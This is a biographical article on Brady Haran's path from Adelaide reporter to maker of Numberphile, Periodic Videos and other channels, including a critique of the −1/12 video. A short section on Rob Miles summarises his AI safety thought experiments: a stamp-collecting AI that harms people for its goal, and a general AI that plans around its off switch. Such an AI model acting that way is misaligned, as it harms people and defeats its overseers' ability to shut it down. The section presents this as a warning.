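# Brady Haran: from newspaper reporter in Adelaide to maker of science channels on YouTube

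## How did a newspaper reporter from Adelaide come to film scientists in Nottingham?

Brady Haran (born 1976) is an Australian-British journalist and filmmaker who makes videos about science and mathematics for YouTube. His largest channel, Numberphile, covers mathematics. Others include Periodic Videos, on chemistry, and Sixty Symbols, on physics and astronomy. In *Space Careers*, an interview for the National Space Centre in Leicester, he said his channels together had just over 11 million subscribers and 1.4 billion views (Hauxwell, 2025).

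Haran came to the university's laboratories with about twelve years of experience as a news reporter, first for a newspaper and then for the BBC. Moriarty (2014), a Nottingham physicist who had appeared in the films for five years, pointed out in *The power of YouTube* that Haran has no formal education in physics, chemistry or mathematics beyond secondary school.

### The newspaper in Adelaide

Brady Haran grew up in Adelaide on space, Lego and Star Wars, and found science and mathematics easy at school. He got his fascination with the Apollo Moon landings from his father, and still has it. But he wanted to work on a newspaper, and he told Hauxwell this was because his father did: "maybe you don't see much past what your dad does." His father, Peter Haran, was also a soldier and wrote books about the Vietnam War, according to the tribute Brady posted on his blog after Peter's death in 2025.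 Brady worked for more than a decade before he found a job with room for both journalism and his interest in Apollo.

Haran studied journalism at university for a year, then left when The Advertiser, Adelaide's big daily newspaper, hired him as a cadet. A cadetship is paid on-the-job training for new reporters, so he learned most of his trade in the newsroom. He stayed about seven years. He moved to Britain in 2002, so the cadetship must have begun around 1995, when he was eighteen or nineteen.

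Haran has called himself "a bit of an everything-journalist" at the paper, and he wrote many science stories only towards the end of his time there. The evidence for that late turn is his own recollection, more than twenty years afterwards, and his later career might incline him to see its beginnings there. But he doesn't make much of it, and he doesn't claim to have been the paper's science reporter.

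The general reporting probably mattered more. A reporter without a specialism asks people about things he does not yet understand, then explains them to readers. Haran describes his videos in much the same way. When Moriarty asked him about his approach, he declined to call the films education or entertainment and said his mission was to "find out interesting stuff and tell other people about it". Moriarty concluded that Haran sees the videos as a form of journalism, which seems right.

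### From the BBC website to a camera

Haran moved to Nottingham in 2002. Moriarty's wording suggests that some of the BBC work came before the move, but Haran, who is probably the better source, says he moved first. He started on the BBC's website, where one of his articles from 2003 was headlined "Fantasy games 'not for geeks'". In 2004 he was also the Nottingham reporter for iCan, a BBC site meant to help people take up local causes.

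Haran told Hauxwell that the BBC moved him towards television and filmmaking because it wanted him to make videos. He reported for East Midlands Today, the BBC's regional television news programme, and for BBC radio stations. Before he filmed any chemists, he also worked on *Alexandra Road*, a "real-life soap opera" that won him one of his BBC Ruby awards.

On the television side, Haran worked as a video journalist, a reporter who films, interviews and edits alone. On a conventional report, the reporter finds the story and asks the questions, a camera operator films, and an editor back at the station cuts the pictures together. Haran dwelt on this difference when he described his career to an audience in Nottingham in January 2013. Brigitte Nerlich, a researcher at the university who had followed his work there since 2008, emphasised in *Bringing science to life* (Nerlich, 2013) that a video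 journalist does it "ALL", and added that the role was quite novel at the time.

A video journalist does not have to wait for a camera operator to be free. The same person films and edits, so the editor has heard the whole conversation and knows what the scientist meant by a remark and what came just before it. Having one person follow the picture, the sound and the answers all at once is a drawback, but a small one in a long conversation with one scientist in an office.

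### What he thought was wrong with science on television

In the same talk, Haran described how a television science story gets made. A researcher makes a breakthrough and publishes it in an important journal, and the researcher's institution sends a press release to newsrooms, where most such releases go in the bin. If one interests a journalist, the journalist has to find a camera operator, and the same few operators are also needed for football and politics. With luck, one is free for a short while, and the two of them go to see the scientist, who has to explain about ten years of research and then reduce it to something simple in a quick interview.

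The crew then films the scientist fiddling with equipment for the camera or walking about looking thoughtful. They may also take the scientist to a supermarket to make the research seem relevant to ordinary life. As the deadline approaches, an editor who knows nothing about the subject cuts the footage, and the boss says how short the report must be. If the journalist is still lucky, the report goes on air.

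Nerlich conceded that this might be a caricature but thought it was close to what really happens. A crew had once filmed her looking pensive with a book. Many in the audience were scientists who appeared in Haran's films, and nobody there had much reason to defend newsroom reporting. But Haran had done the job he was describing, and he had been making the complaint for some time. In 2009 he told a workshop for student journalists that traditional television reporting of science was "a little bit boring", according to The Linc's *project tries to make science news interesting* (2009), a report in a Lincoln student newspaper. In *A Public Lecture*, Haran (2011) promised a Nottingham audience something on his experience of science journalism in the mainstream media, along with his favourite out-takes.

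Nearly all the problems in his story come from a lack of time, which working alone only partly solves. A video journalist needs no camera operator, but still has a deadline, a boss and a two-minute slot, and still needs a breakthrough to get the story past the news desk. If Haran's diagnosis was correct, he could not fix these problems while making news bulletins, however good he became with a camera.

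His alternative came from sport. He asked the audience to imagine television covering football in this way. Nerlich didn't describe the result, but presumably football would be shown only when somebody won a trophy, and the captain would get twenty seconds to explain the season. Real football coverage includes every goal and every indiscretion, and the bad weeks as well as the good ones. Supporters go on what Haran called a journey with the people involved, so they care what happens to them.

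Football drew crowds before it was filmed, and it supplies a result every week, whereas a research group may go for months with nothing to show. Perhaps broadcasters cover football so closely because people already care about it. The comparison therefore cannot establish that an audience for everyday science exists, but it does suggest a way to find out. By then, doing so had become cheaper. Haran said that cameras and editing software cost less than they used to, and that people could learn to film for themselves.

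### Test Tube

In 2007, Haran became filmmaker-in-residence for Nottingham Science City under an agreement between the BBC and the University of Nottingham. His first idea was a documentary about a year in the life of working scientists. He called the project Test Tube and posted raw footage and short films while he was still shooting, instead of cutting a year's footage to an hour and showing it only at the end, as such films usually do. He used a production blog and a YouTube account called nottinghamscience, and invited viewers to send suggestions.

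An unedited clip on YouTube did not have to fit a time slot or get a news desk's approval, so it did not need a breakthrough. Haran could film the boring parts of research and the disappointing ones, such as a failed experiment or a rejected grant application. According to Nerlich, the aim from the start was to cover every moment of science in real time and to tell the story honestly.

In *Science in Nottingham*, the local blogger Foster (2008) described coming across the videos that spring. Messages on Twitter about YouTube videos of Nottingham scientists led Foster to a year-long project that people could watch as it happened. The main attraction was the university's new hot-air balloon, but Foster also spent "an interesting 8 minutes" following a researcher named Aziz around a laboratory that Aziz was about to move into. A news editor would probably not have given eight minutes to an empty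 room, but at least one viewer with no stake in the project was glad to have watched it. The science writer Philip Ball later described the simplicity of Haran's short films as "sometimes verging on banality", which he meant as praise because he thought it took confidence and skill to strip things down so far.

Haran was also lucky that some of his scientists had been looking for ways to reach the public well before he arrived. The chemist Martyn Poliakoff works on supercritical fluids, gases compressed until they are nearly as dense as liquids. They can replace more harmful solvents in chemical processes. In 2004 a research council paid for a "public awareness scientist" to help his group explain its work, and in 2005 she demonstrated supercritical fluids to shoppers in the middle of Nottingham. In *From Test-Tube to YouTube*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Poliakoff (2017) recalled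 that Test Tube then asked him to describe essentially the same experiment on video.

The experiment works well on camera. A small sealed vessel holds a liquid with gas above it. As the vessel warms, the liquid expands and becomes less dense, while the trapped gas becomes denser. When the two densities are equal, the vessel contains only one fluid. When it cools, liquid and gas separate again in what Poliakoff calls a storm. He and Haran became friends over this film. A few weeks later Haran came back and proposed making a video about every chemical element, and Poliakoff told him the idea was mad.

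Nerlich is emphatic that Haran did not work for the university or do marketing for it when he made Test Tube, and that nobody else reviewed the films before they went up. Chris Rudd, one of the university's pro-vice-chancellors, oversaw the project. In the University of Nottingham's *Test Tube celebrates 300th video*, he credited it with catapulting the university into the limelight and with "more impact per pound than any other form of science communication". That last claim should be treated as a manager's praise for his own institution's project. But the two descriptions are compatible, because Haran decided what to film, cut and publish, and the university gained from the result, as Nerlich acknowledges. The university also put up with the failed experiments, which it probably would not have done if it had wanted only advertising.

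The sources differ slightly on when Haran's work at the university began. Ball puts the residency in 2007, while Poliakoff remembers the university starting its Test Tube channel in 2008, and Nerlich also dates Haran's work there from 2008. The residency may have begun in 2007, with most people at the university first noticing the films in early 2008. That would fit all three accounts, as well as Foster's report that the year-long project was still under way in April 2008.

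### When he left the BBC

Haran moved from the BBC to YouTube gradually. He told Hauxwell that the science videos began as "a few little side projects" with the university, and that he turned to YouTube full-time once the channels had become popular. This makes it harder to tell when his BBC career ended, and the sources disagree.

The earliest date comes from *Communicating Research to the Public through YouTube*, an impact case study in which the University of Nottingham describes the public effect of its research for a national assessment that influences funding. The case study describes Haran as "then a freelance BBC journalist" when the physics department began working with him in 2007. The same sentence says he was making films about the chemical elements before that, but according to Poliakoff, the first element films were shot between 9 June and 17 July 2008. The university compiled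 the document about five years after these events and evidently got the order wrong in this passage. Even if the phrase were accurate for 2007, it would not show that Haran had left the BBC, because a freelance BBC journalist still works for the BBC.

Poliakoff's recollection suggests a later date. He told Emm (2018), in *Professor Sir Martyn Poliakoff is a YouTube Sensation*, an interview for the Nottingham magazine LeftLion, that Haran "was still working at BBC East Midlands" during that summer of filming. This is also a recollection, given ten years later, but Poliakoff explained that there is little news in the summer, so they could pack the filming in, and that Haran was working at all hours of the day and night. People misremember circumstances like these less easily than dates. The residency also supports his account, since the BBC would have had no obvious reason to be a party to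 the agreement if Haran had already left.

In May 2009, The Linc described Haran as a former BBC journalist who had "recently left" to work as a freelance. Unlike the other two accounts, this report was written at the time. Haran therefore left the BBC between mid-July 2008 and May 2009, and the word "recently" suggests the later part of that period, around the turn of the year or in the first months of 2009. The May 2009 limit is firm, but the July 2008 limit is only probable because it rests mainly on Poliakoff's memory.

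## How were the channels founded, and who makes and pays for them?

### Periodic Videos

Before Haran left the BBC, he had filmed Periodic Videos, the series that made him known on YouTube. The series, also called The Periodic Table of Videos, grew out of Test Tube. The University of Nottingham (2011) described his residency there as lasting a year. It began in September 2007, according to *«The periodic table of videos»*, a journal article on the series and its use in schools. He started on the elements about nine months later.

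Poliakoff called the idea mad for a practical reason. Haran wanted a video for each of the 118 elements. Sodium and hydrogen are easy to film because they explode, but chemists had made only a few atoms of several very heavy elements, and in 2008 nobody had made any of element 117. In *Conveying the Excitement of Chemistry on YouTube*, Haran and Poliakoff (2013) admitted that they ignored this problem in the excitement of filming. Poliakoff's lack of knowledge sometimes showed in the videos. The original one on hassium, element 108, opens with him saying that he knows nothing about it and asking whether they should make something up. He told Emm that he had not known Haran was recording, and that the hassium video was his favourite of the series.

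Haran remembers the beginning differently. In the Numberphile podcast episode *The Singing Banana* (2019), he recalled being in the audience when Poliakoff explained how the series started. "I couldn't believe the story he told," Haran said. He told Poliakoff so afterwards, and Poliakoff has since changed his account. Haran did not say what they disagreed about. Poliakoff's 2017 lecture and 2018 interview match, so both may give the corrected version.

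Poliakoff had to find the money. He found it near the end of a financial year and had to spend it fast, which helps to explain why they made 120 films in five weeks: one for each element, an introduction and a trailer. Together the films run for four hours and seven minutes. Poliakoff did not give the sum in his lecture, but it was probably small. *Informing public understanding of nanoscience and materials for energy applications*, a University of Nottingham case study from the chemists, quotes a 2009 review of British chemistry that praised the series for reaching "more than a thousand individuals per pound invested". The videos had about 15 million views by May 2011, and fewer in 2009, so the reviewers must have been counting an investment of less than £15,000. They presumably left out the chemists' salaries.

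The site opened before filming ended. India Education Diary's *University Of Nottingham expert's YouTube science series celebrates 15th birthday*, a reprinted university press release, dates the launch to 24 June 2008, about two weeks after filming began. That fits with one of Poliakoff's slides, which shows a BBC Turkish service report on the site dated 16 July, the day before filming ended.

The chemists had expected a quick summer project, but viewers asked for more. Poliakoff and Haran, the filmmaker, made a film about gold, silver and bronze for the Beijing Olympics, another when the Large Hadron Collider leaked helium, and another on that year's Nobel Prize. Poliakoff became the main presenter, and about ten colleagues joined him. Stephen Liddle, Peter Licence, Deborah Kays and the technician Neil Barnes demonstrated many of the experiments. Samantha Tang, Poliakoff's public awareness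 scientist, helped to run the project.

### Sixty Symbols

The physicists noticed how much attention the chemists were getting. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Philip Moriarty* (2016), Moriarty remembered their reaction as "Maybe we should talk to this guy". He said he could not stress enough that the inspiration for Sixty Symbols came from Haran. The University of Nottingham's physics case study begins instead with the department's own wish to reach a wider public through social media. Both accounts can be true, but Moriarty's deserves more weight because he had nothing to gain by crediting somebody else, whereas the university wrote the case study to show what its physicists had achieved.

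Haran first tried out several physics films on the Test Tube channel. Physics has no periodic table to work through, so the format needed some adapting. According to Poliakoff, the physicists came up with a substitute after looking at the grid that Microsoft Word displays when a user inserts a symbol. They would make films about sixty symbols used in physics and astronomy, using each one to introduce a topic. The Greek letter psi, for example, stands for the wave function in quantum mechanics. The name Sixty Symbols stayed when the films moved on to other subjects.

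Sources disagree on the launch date. The university gives February 2009, while Wikipedia puts the first video in April. Haran may have opened the channel in February and posted nothing until April. The Linc reported in May 2009 that, alongside Test Tube, Haran was working on two science projects with the university, presumably Periodic Videos and Sixty Symbols, but that fits either date. April seems the safer date for the first film, because the university was writing four years later and muddled the order of events elsewhere in the same document.

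The astronomer Michael Merrifield was among the first presenters. He made a 2009 film on redshift, the stretching of light from distant galaxies. By July 2013, fifteen researchers had presented films, from professors to a doctoral student, James Clewett. They included Moriarty, who uses microscopes to move single atoms, and the particle theorists Ed Copeland and Antonio Padilla. Moriarty thought having so many presenters made the films more credible, since he could not speak with any authority about particle physics or astrophysics himself.

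Sixty Symbols also attracted a paying customer, the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), the research council responsible for Britain's large scientific facilities, which wanted films about those facilities in a similar style. A consortium headed by Merrifield, a professor, won the contract through an open call. The council paid £70,500 in 2010 and a further £18,000 in 2012 for the series, called Backstage Science. Although Merrifield led the bid, Haran introduced a film shot at a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, as part of "my new series" on his blog, Periodic Videos (2011). The university's case studies give no price for any of Haran's other films.

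In *Sixty Symbols*, a second physics case study covering the years to 2020, the University of Nottingham reports that the Ogden Trust funded a presenter, Becky Smethurst, as "Sixty Symbols Fellow" from February 2017 to September 2018. She divided her time between her own research and new videos, and later started her own YouTube channel. Viewers can also support Sixty Symbols through Patreon, a website where people make regular payments to someone whose work they like.

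### Numberphile

Numberphile began with a grant from YouTube. The company approached Haran, said it had grants for new channels, and asked what he would make if he started another educational channel. He had two ideas, one for astronomy and one for mathematics, and to his surprise YouTube paid for both.

The grants were part of a much bigger scheme. YouTube had until then relied on its users to produce videos, and was now paying for original programmes to compete with television. *YouTube launches numberphile* (2011), a report in the Cambridge-based online mathematics magazine *Plus*, put the budget at up to $100 million for about 100 channels, an average of up to about $1 million each. But the rumoured contributors included Madonna and Jay-Z, so the average is a poor guide to what a maker of mathematics films received.

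Numberphile launched on 11 November 2011 (11/11/11), and Haran planned to release two videos a week from January 2012, each about a number. He had already based videos on individual elements and symbols, and he thought that starting from a number would be less intimidating than starting from mathematics.

He also needed a mathematician, and James Grime had just written to him. Grime grew up in Nottingham, took a doctorate at York and was working for Cambridge, travelling with an Enigma machine to give talks about codebreaking. He already made mathematics videos on his own channel, singingbanana. He had seen Periodic Videos and tried to persuade people at Cambridge to do the same for mathematics, but "Cambridge shrugged". He was also a fan of Bibledex, Haran's series of films in which academics talk about each book of the Bible, and he told Haran he would be glad to help if there was ever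 a mathematics channel.

Grime offered to help behind the scenes, but Haran put him in front of the camera. Haran turns down about nine in ten such offers because he is too busy. Grime thinks amicable numbers may have won Haran over at their first meeting. Two numbers are amicable if the proper divisors of each (those smaller than the number itself) add up to the other. The proper divisors of 220 are 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 20, 22, 44, 55 and 110, which add up to 284, and those of 284 are 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142, which add up to 220. Haran said that facts like this still give him chills.

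Grime presented the first Numberphile video and believes that he and Haran found the channel's tone together. Haran wanted the films to look gritty at first, so they filmed near an underpass covered in graffiti. Grime protested that he was "really not urban", and Haran soon gave up on such locations. The rule of one number per film also loosened, as Grime had hoped it would once the channel had an audience.

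In 2011 Haran formed a company, Periodic Videos Ltd. It shares its name with the chemistry channel, but according to the University of Nottingham, he set it up to support the extra work that came with funding from Google, which owns YouTube. At the time, he was running several channels, one of them with no university department behind it.

Other backers followed YouTube. In *The Zeeman Medal*, a blog post about an award he received for communicating mathematics, Haran described the support of two of them as crucial: the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute (MSRI) in Berkeley, California, now called SLMath, and the trading firm Jane Street. He also thanked the online course company Brilliant and the channel's supporters on Patreon. Jane Street can recruit from an audience that likes mathematics, and a recent Numberphile podcast page invites listeners to find out about the firm's internships.

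In the same post, Haran singled out Pete McPartlan, an artist, animator and editor who has worked on Numberphile for many years. The people on screen come from a wider range of places than those on the earlier channels. Padilla came from Sixty Symbols, but Grime had no post at Nottingham, and Haran also interviewed Tony DeRose, a researcher at the film studio Pixar. A channel started with a chemistry department's help will naturally show that department's chemists, but YouTube had no staff of mathematicians to offer, so Haran could film anyone who would talk to him.

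His astronomy idea became Deep Sky Videos, which he made with Merrifield and other Nottingham astronomers. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the channel started in October 2011, a few weeks before Numberphile. In late 2014 Haran added Objectivity, which shows historic objects and manuscripts, often from the archives of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

### Computerphile

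Computerphile, Numberphile's sister channel, covers computer science. TheTVDB's episode list, *Computerphile*, dates the channel's welcome video to 15 April 2013 and its first proper film to 17 May. The film was about an arcade machine that a member of Nottingham Hackspace, a community workshop, built to play Defender, a favourite game from his teens.

Most of the early presenters worked at the university. David Brailsford, an emeritus professor who had chosen computer science before it was an academic subject, explained data compression and the history of Unix. Tom Rodden, Derek McAuley and Steve Bagley were also regulars. Presenters from Haran's existing channels appeared too. Clewett talked about layers of abstraction in a computer, and in January 2014 Poliakoff showed a soft toy Macintosh that its owner could throw when the real one crashed. Tom Scott, from outside the university, explained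 why websites should not store passwords carelessly and why programmers dread time zones.

Accounts differ on whose channel Computerphile is. Poliakoff credited his colleagues in computing with starting it. Marco Arment, an app developer filmed for the channel in 2016, thanked Haran for his "skilled interviewing and editing" in *My interview on Computerphile* (2016) and was pleased to appear on "one of his channels". But a guest who discussed an early webcam wrote in Status-Q's *Computerphile* that Sean Riley creates the channel. Matt Godbolt, a programmer who made a series on how processors work, also dealt with Riley and described him in *Behind the Scenes* as the person who films and edits the videos.

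The episode list helps reconcile these accounts. It credits Riley with filming and editing as early as 23 May 2013, six days after the first film. Haran occasionally appears as an interviewer. He toured the computing centre at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in September 2013. In 2014 he asked a YouTube engineer how the site recommends videos, and in 2015 he asked the computer scientist Donald Knuth why he doesn't use email. Arment probably met Haran on one of these outings. Riley has made most of the films from the beginning, but Haran launched the channel, which shares part of its name with Numberphile.

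It is less clear who paid for Computerphile's launch. The university named Numberphile and Deep Sky Videos as channels started with Google's grants, but not Computerphile, which began about a year and a half later.

### Rob Miles and AI safety

Computerphile was also where Rob Miles began making videos. Miles is now well known for explaining AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, including systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. He studied computer science at Nottingham, where the channel did much of its filming, so he was probably easy for it to reach. According to Pour, in the podcast episode *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, Miles first took the subject seriously because of reading Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

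Miles's first film in the list, from 22 July 2014, is about public key cryptography, and two more that September cover search methods and the mathematical idea of a space. He turned to general AI on 1 May 2015 with "Holy Grail of AI". "Deadly Truth of General AI?" followed on 17 June. In it he imagined a machine whose makers gave it only one goal, to collect as many stamps as possible. A sufficiently capable version would use any means that brought in more stamps, even if they killed people. He wanted viewers to stop assuming that a very intelligent machine would want what a human collector wants.

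He went on to "AI Self Improvement" in July 2015, about an AI that is better than people at designing AI, and "Why Asimov's Laws of Robotics Don't Work" in November. In "AI Safety", from 3 February 2016, he argued that researchers should work out how to make AI safe before working out how to build it. He explained one of the reasons in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021). A program that can beat any human at the board game Go can only play Go, so its makers can still switch it off. A general system would act in the whole world, which includes the off switch and the people trying to use it, so it could plan around them as a Go program plans around its opponent's moves.

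By then Miles had his own YouTube channel, which his Patreon supporters and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for separately. He took no income from YouTube. He had named Stampy, a bot that helps answer viewers' questions, after the stamp collector.

Haran deserves a little credit for this. He launched the channel where Miles found his first audience, and Numberphile's popularity probably helped that audience grow. But Miles brought the subject with him, and Riley was already doing most of the filming. TheTVDB's summaries mention Haran in several other films but in none of those with Miles. If anyone behind the camera encouraged Miles to keep coming back to AI, it was more likely Riley.

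### Haran and the university

In January 2013, Nerlich wrote that Haran did not work for the university, Google or "any other institution". That July, Haran and Poliakoff published their editorial about Periodic Videos in a chemistry journal, with the School of Chemistry at Nottingham listed as the address for both.

The address is weak evidence that Haran had a job there, because journals expect authors to supply an address and the School of Chemistry was the obvious choice for an article about its own chemists. In the text, Haran and Poliakoff describe the project as a collaboration between the chemists and "a professional filmmaker". The university's physicists later called him "our collaborator" and an "ex-BBC freelance journalist". Nerlich was also in a good position to know. Haran may have had some honorary or visiting status in 2013, but nothing suggests that the university employed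 him.

Haran became more financially independent over time. In the summer of 2008 he depended on money that Poliakoff had found. The research council's contract went to a group headed by a Nottingham professor. From 2011 he had his own company and grants from Google, and later sponsors and patrons as well. The university continued to provide laboratories and scientists, whose salaries it paid.

Outsiders have often assumed that the channels belong to the university. BBC News' *Periodic tables professor Martyn Poliakoff is cult hit* called the chemistry films part of "a University of Nottingham project". The physicists wrote in their second case study that "we developed" Sixty Symbols in collaboration with Haran, and they had a reason to put it that way because funding was at stake. The description under a Sixty Symbols video, as TheTVDB reproduces it, divides the credit more simply: the project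 "features scientists from The University of Nottingham" and the videos are "by Brady Haran".

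## How does he make the videos, and what do they achieve?

Most of the films begin as a conversation in somebody's office. Meghan Gray, a Nottingham astronomer who appears in Sixty Symbols and Deep Sky Videos, said that half an hour of chatting to Haran let her reach tens of thousands of people. The University of Nottingham said in 2011 that Haran and the chemists worked "without a script or a story board". The scientists know the topic and may have prepared an explanation, but they do not know what Haran will ask. Moriarty wrote that one perceptive question could wreck a prepared explanation within seconds of the start of filming. Ed Copeland told Moriarty that Haran's questions "can leave you a bit flummoxed".

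Haran told Moriarty that perhaps his most important role was to ask questions on the viewers' behalf. He said he tries to think what they would ask if they were in the room, which may not be what the scientist wants to talk about. After years of interviews he presumably knows a good deal more than most of his audience, but he told Hauxwell that he thinks it important to "play the fool a little bit". This helps the viewers and puts the scientist at ease. Sometimes he saves the really complicated questions for the end of an interview, after he has put the camera down.

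Haran then edits the films alone, according to his 2013 editorial with Poliakoff. The scientists generally first see a film on YouTube, by which time it may already have thousands of views and hundreds of comments. Moriarty could see the sense in this, because Haran can publish quickly and the films are more focused than they would be with academics "constantly sticking our noses in". But viewers may criticise a mistake before the person who made it knows it is in the film.

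Haran also leaves in things a press office would probably cut. Nerlich mentions a film in which Moriarty gets into a mess writing Boltzmann's equation for entropy because he is trying to write it as it appears on Boltzmann's gravestone. In another, the state of a laboratory notebook amazed a viewer whose own university would never have tolerated it. Nerlich thought such moments showed the hard work and humanity in research. She also said the scientists learn to trust Haran over time.

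All this is normal in journalism, where reporters do not usually let the people they interview approve the story. It is one reason to take Haran seriously when he declines to call the films education. A teacher decides what a class should know and checks that they have learned it, while Haran's job ends once he has told people something interesting. *On Promotion and Public Engagement* (2018), an essay on universities' use of YouTube, puts Periodic Videos closer to a web series than to an online course or university marketing. If the films are journalism, Haran does not have to prove that anyone learned from them, but they still have to be accurate.

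### Moriarty's objections

Moriarty had appeared in about 45 of the films by March 2014 and had argued with Haran about equations more than once. Haran wanted none, because they would lose most viewers. Moriarty replied that physics without mathematics was like a guitarist playing alone instead of with a band. Haran compared explaining physics without equations to telling someone who speaks no English about Shakespeare. They miss the beauty and cleverness, but they can still learn the story and why it matters, whereas "stubbornly reading them Hamlet in English will achieve nothing". Moriarty admitted that Haran almost always wins these arguments.

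Haran's comparison works well for viewers who will never learn the language, but less well for sixteen-year-olds who might, and Sixty Symbols has plenty of those. Moriarty also worried about what happens to the story in translation, because academics like to lay the groundwork and build an explanation carefully, while journalists want to reach the headline quickly. He wrote that physics is hard and that a clip of a few minutes can make it look easy. He cited Richard Feynman, who told people wanting a brief account of his work on quantum electrodynamics that if he could explain it in a minute, it would not be worth the Nobel prize.

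Moriarty also doubted how much viewers learn, because learning takes at least as much effort from the student as from the teacher, and watching a video takes very little. He quoted Frank Noschese, a physics teacher in New York, who calls education by video "pseudoteaching" because students do not actively engage with the material. Haran could answer that he never promised to teach, but that answer was not enough for Moriarty, who is a teacher.

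In 2013 Moriarty decided to leave Sixty Symbols because he thought he had misrepresented important physics in a couple of the films. Then a sixteen-year-old in Dublin wrote that the videos had inspired him to pursue a career in science. The boy had got an A in his Junior Certificate, an Irish school examination, after scraping Bs and Cs. Moriarty, who had studied in Dublin, found the message humbling and stayed. A film can inspire someone and still misrepresent the physics, but he decided that he could live with "a few qualms".

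Women who appear in the films also face comments about their appearance, which Gray said she receives far more often than her male colleagues do. These comments can be unpleasant whether they are meant to flatter or to be nasty, she said, "and the scientific message becomes secondary". Other viewers tend to rebuke the commenters quickly, which she found heartening. Moriarty thought the comments on Haran's channels were better than most on YouTube, and at times erudite, but his research group's usual advice was not to read them.

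### Do the whole numbers add up to −1/12?

In January 2014, two months before Moriarty's article appeared, Haran published the Numberphile video that has drawn the most criticism from mathematicians. In the eight-minute video, Antonio (Tony) Padilla, with Copeland, used only school algebra to argue that the infinite sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12.

Padilla starts with a different series, A = 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …. The sum is 1 after an odd number of terms and 0 after an even number. Padilla sets A equal to the average, 1/2.

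Next comes B = 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …. He writes B out twice, moves the second copy one place to the right, and adds the columns:

1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …

0 + 1 − 2 + 3 − …

The total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which is A. So 2B = 1/2, and B = 1/4.

Finally he takes S = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … and subtracts B from it. The odd numbers cancel and the even ones double, which leaves 4 + 8 + 12 + …, or 4S. So S − 1/4 = 4S, and therefore S = −1/12.

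In ordinary mathematics, an infinite series has a sum only if its running totals settle towards some number. The running totals of A alternate between 1 and 0. Those of B go 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, and those of S go 1, 3, 6, 10 and keep growing. By this definition none of the three has a sum, so Padilla cannot give them values and do algebra with them, and his argument fails at its first line.

Mathematicians do have other definitions of a sum, and A and B have sums under some of them. Cesàro's method averages the running totals. For A, the averages are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which approach 1/2, as James Grime explained in another Numberphile video. Abel's method multiplies the terms by t, t², t³ and so on, where t is slightly less than 1, and then lets t approach 1. This turns B into t/(1 + t)², which approaches 1/4. Padilla's step of moving a series one place to the right is also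 valid under Abel's method.

The last step is the main problem, because Abel's method turns S into t/(1 − t)², which grows without limit as t approaches 1, so S gets no finite value. No other method that allows the moves Padilla made with B can give S a finite value either. If S had one, he could shift a copy of it one place to the right and subtract, which would give 1 + 1 + 1 + … = 0. Doing the same to that series would give 1 = 0.

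Padilla also drops some zeros, treating S − B, which is really 0 + 4 + 0 + 8 + …, as 4 + 8 + 12 + …. Dropping zeros can change the answer, as the mathematician Arick Shao shows in *1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + ...= WTF?*. By Cesàro's method, 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + … comes to 2/3, but without the zeros it is A, which comes to 1/2.

The number −1/12 does, however, have a mathematical basis in the Riemann zeta function. For any s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. At s = 2, for instance, it is π²/6, or about 1.645. At s = −1, the series becomes 1 + 2 + 3 + …, which has no sum. But there is exactly one way to extend the function smoothly, in the strict sense called analytic, to every complex number except 1, and the extended function equals −1/12 at s = −1.

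ζ(−1) = −1/12 is true, but getting from there to Padilla's claim requires replacing ζ(−1) with a formula that does not work at −1. Polster and Ross (2014), in *Lies, damn lies and YouTube*, a column for the newspaper The Age, explained the switch with a simpler case. The series 1 + x + x² + … adds up to 1/(1 − x) when x lies between −1 and 1. At x = −1 the fraction equals 1/2, but the series becomes A, or 1 − 1 + 1 − …, which does not add up to anything.

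Defining the sum through the zeta function also means giving up some ordinary arithmetic. Subtracting the 1 from 1 + 2 + 3 + … should leave −13/12, but Shao shows that a natural way of extending the method to 2 + 3 + 4 + … gives −7/12.

### The critics and the replies

The critics, who knew about the zeta function, objected to the words "sum" and "proof". Shao heard of the video when a student in his analysis course asked how it fitted with what he had just taught about divergent series. He would have kept the argument in the video if Padilla had called it a heuristic and warned viewers that several steps do not work as shown. Polster and Ross said flatly that the claim was false. According to Physics Today, Phil Plait had to revise his Slate blog post about the video after complaints.

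Evelyn Lamb, who usually liked Numberphile, made the best case that the video could do harm. In Scientific American's *Does 1+2+3... Really Equal -1/12?*, she wrote that it reinforced a misconception she often met as a teacher, that mathematicians change the rules for no apparent reason and students cannot hope to know what is allowed. The surprise depends on viewers taking "sum" in its usual sense, but Padilla was using the word in a different sense.

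Near the end, Haran asked whether you would get −1/12 if you kept adding whole numbers on a calculator for ever and then pressed equals. Padilla answered, "You have to go to infinity, Brady!" Lamb wrote that the answer should have been "No!" Haran had asked what a sensible viewer would ask, which he says is his job. But his method also needs a straight answer, or an interviewer who knows enough to press for one. Letting Padilla see the film before publication would not have helped, because Padilla had left out the explanation on purpose, but another mathematician might have caught the problem.

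In his written reply, Padilla agreed that nobody should manipulate divergent series carelessly, but said his own steps worked because each matches a legitimate one. If each whole number n is replaced with 1/nᶻ, all the series converge for large enough z, so the algebra is valid. His last step becomes S(z) − B(z) = 2¹⁻ᶻ S(z). Analytic continuation extends this equation to z = −1, where 2¹⁻ᶻ is 4, so S − B = 4S is true as a statement about functions.

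This is a good defence of the equations, though viewers of the short film could not have known that the equations were about functions. Padilla also openly said that he knew the zeta function gave −1/12, worked backwards to 1/2 and 1/4, and started the film with the value he thought would upset a layman least. He wanted an argument that people with little mathematics could follow, and he thought that getting so many of them to debate divergent sums "cannot be a bad thing".

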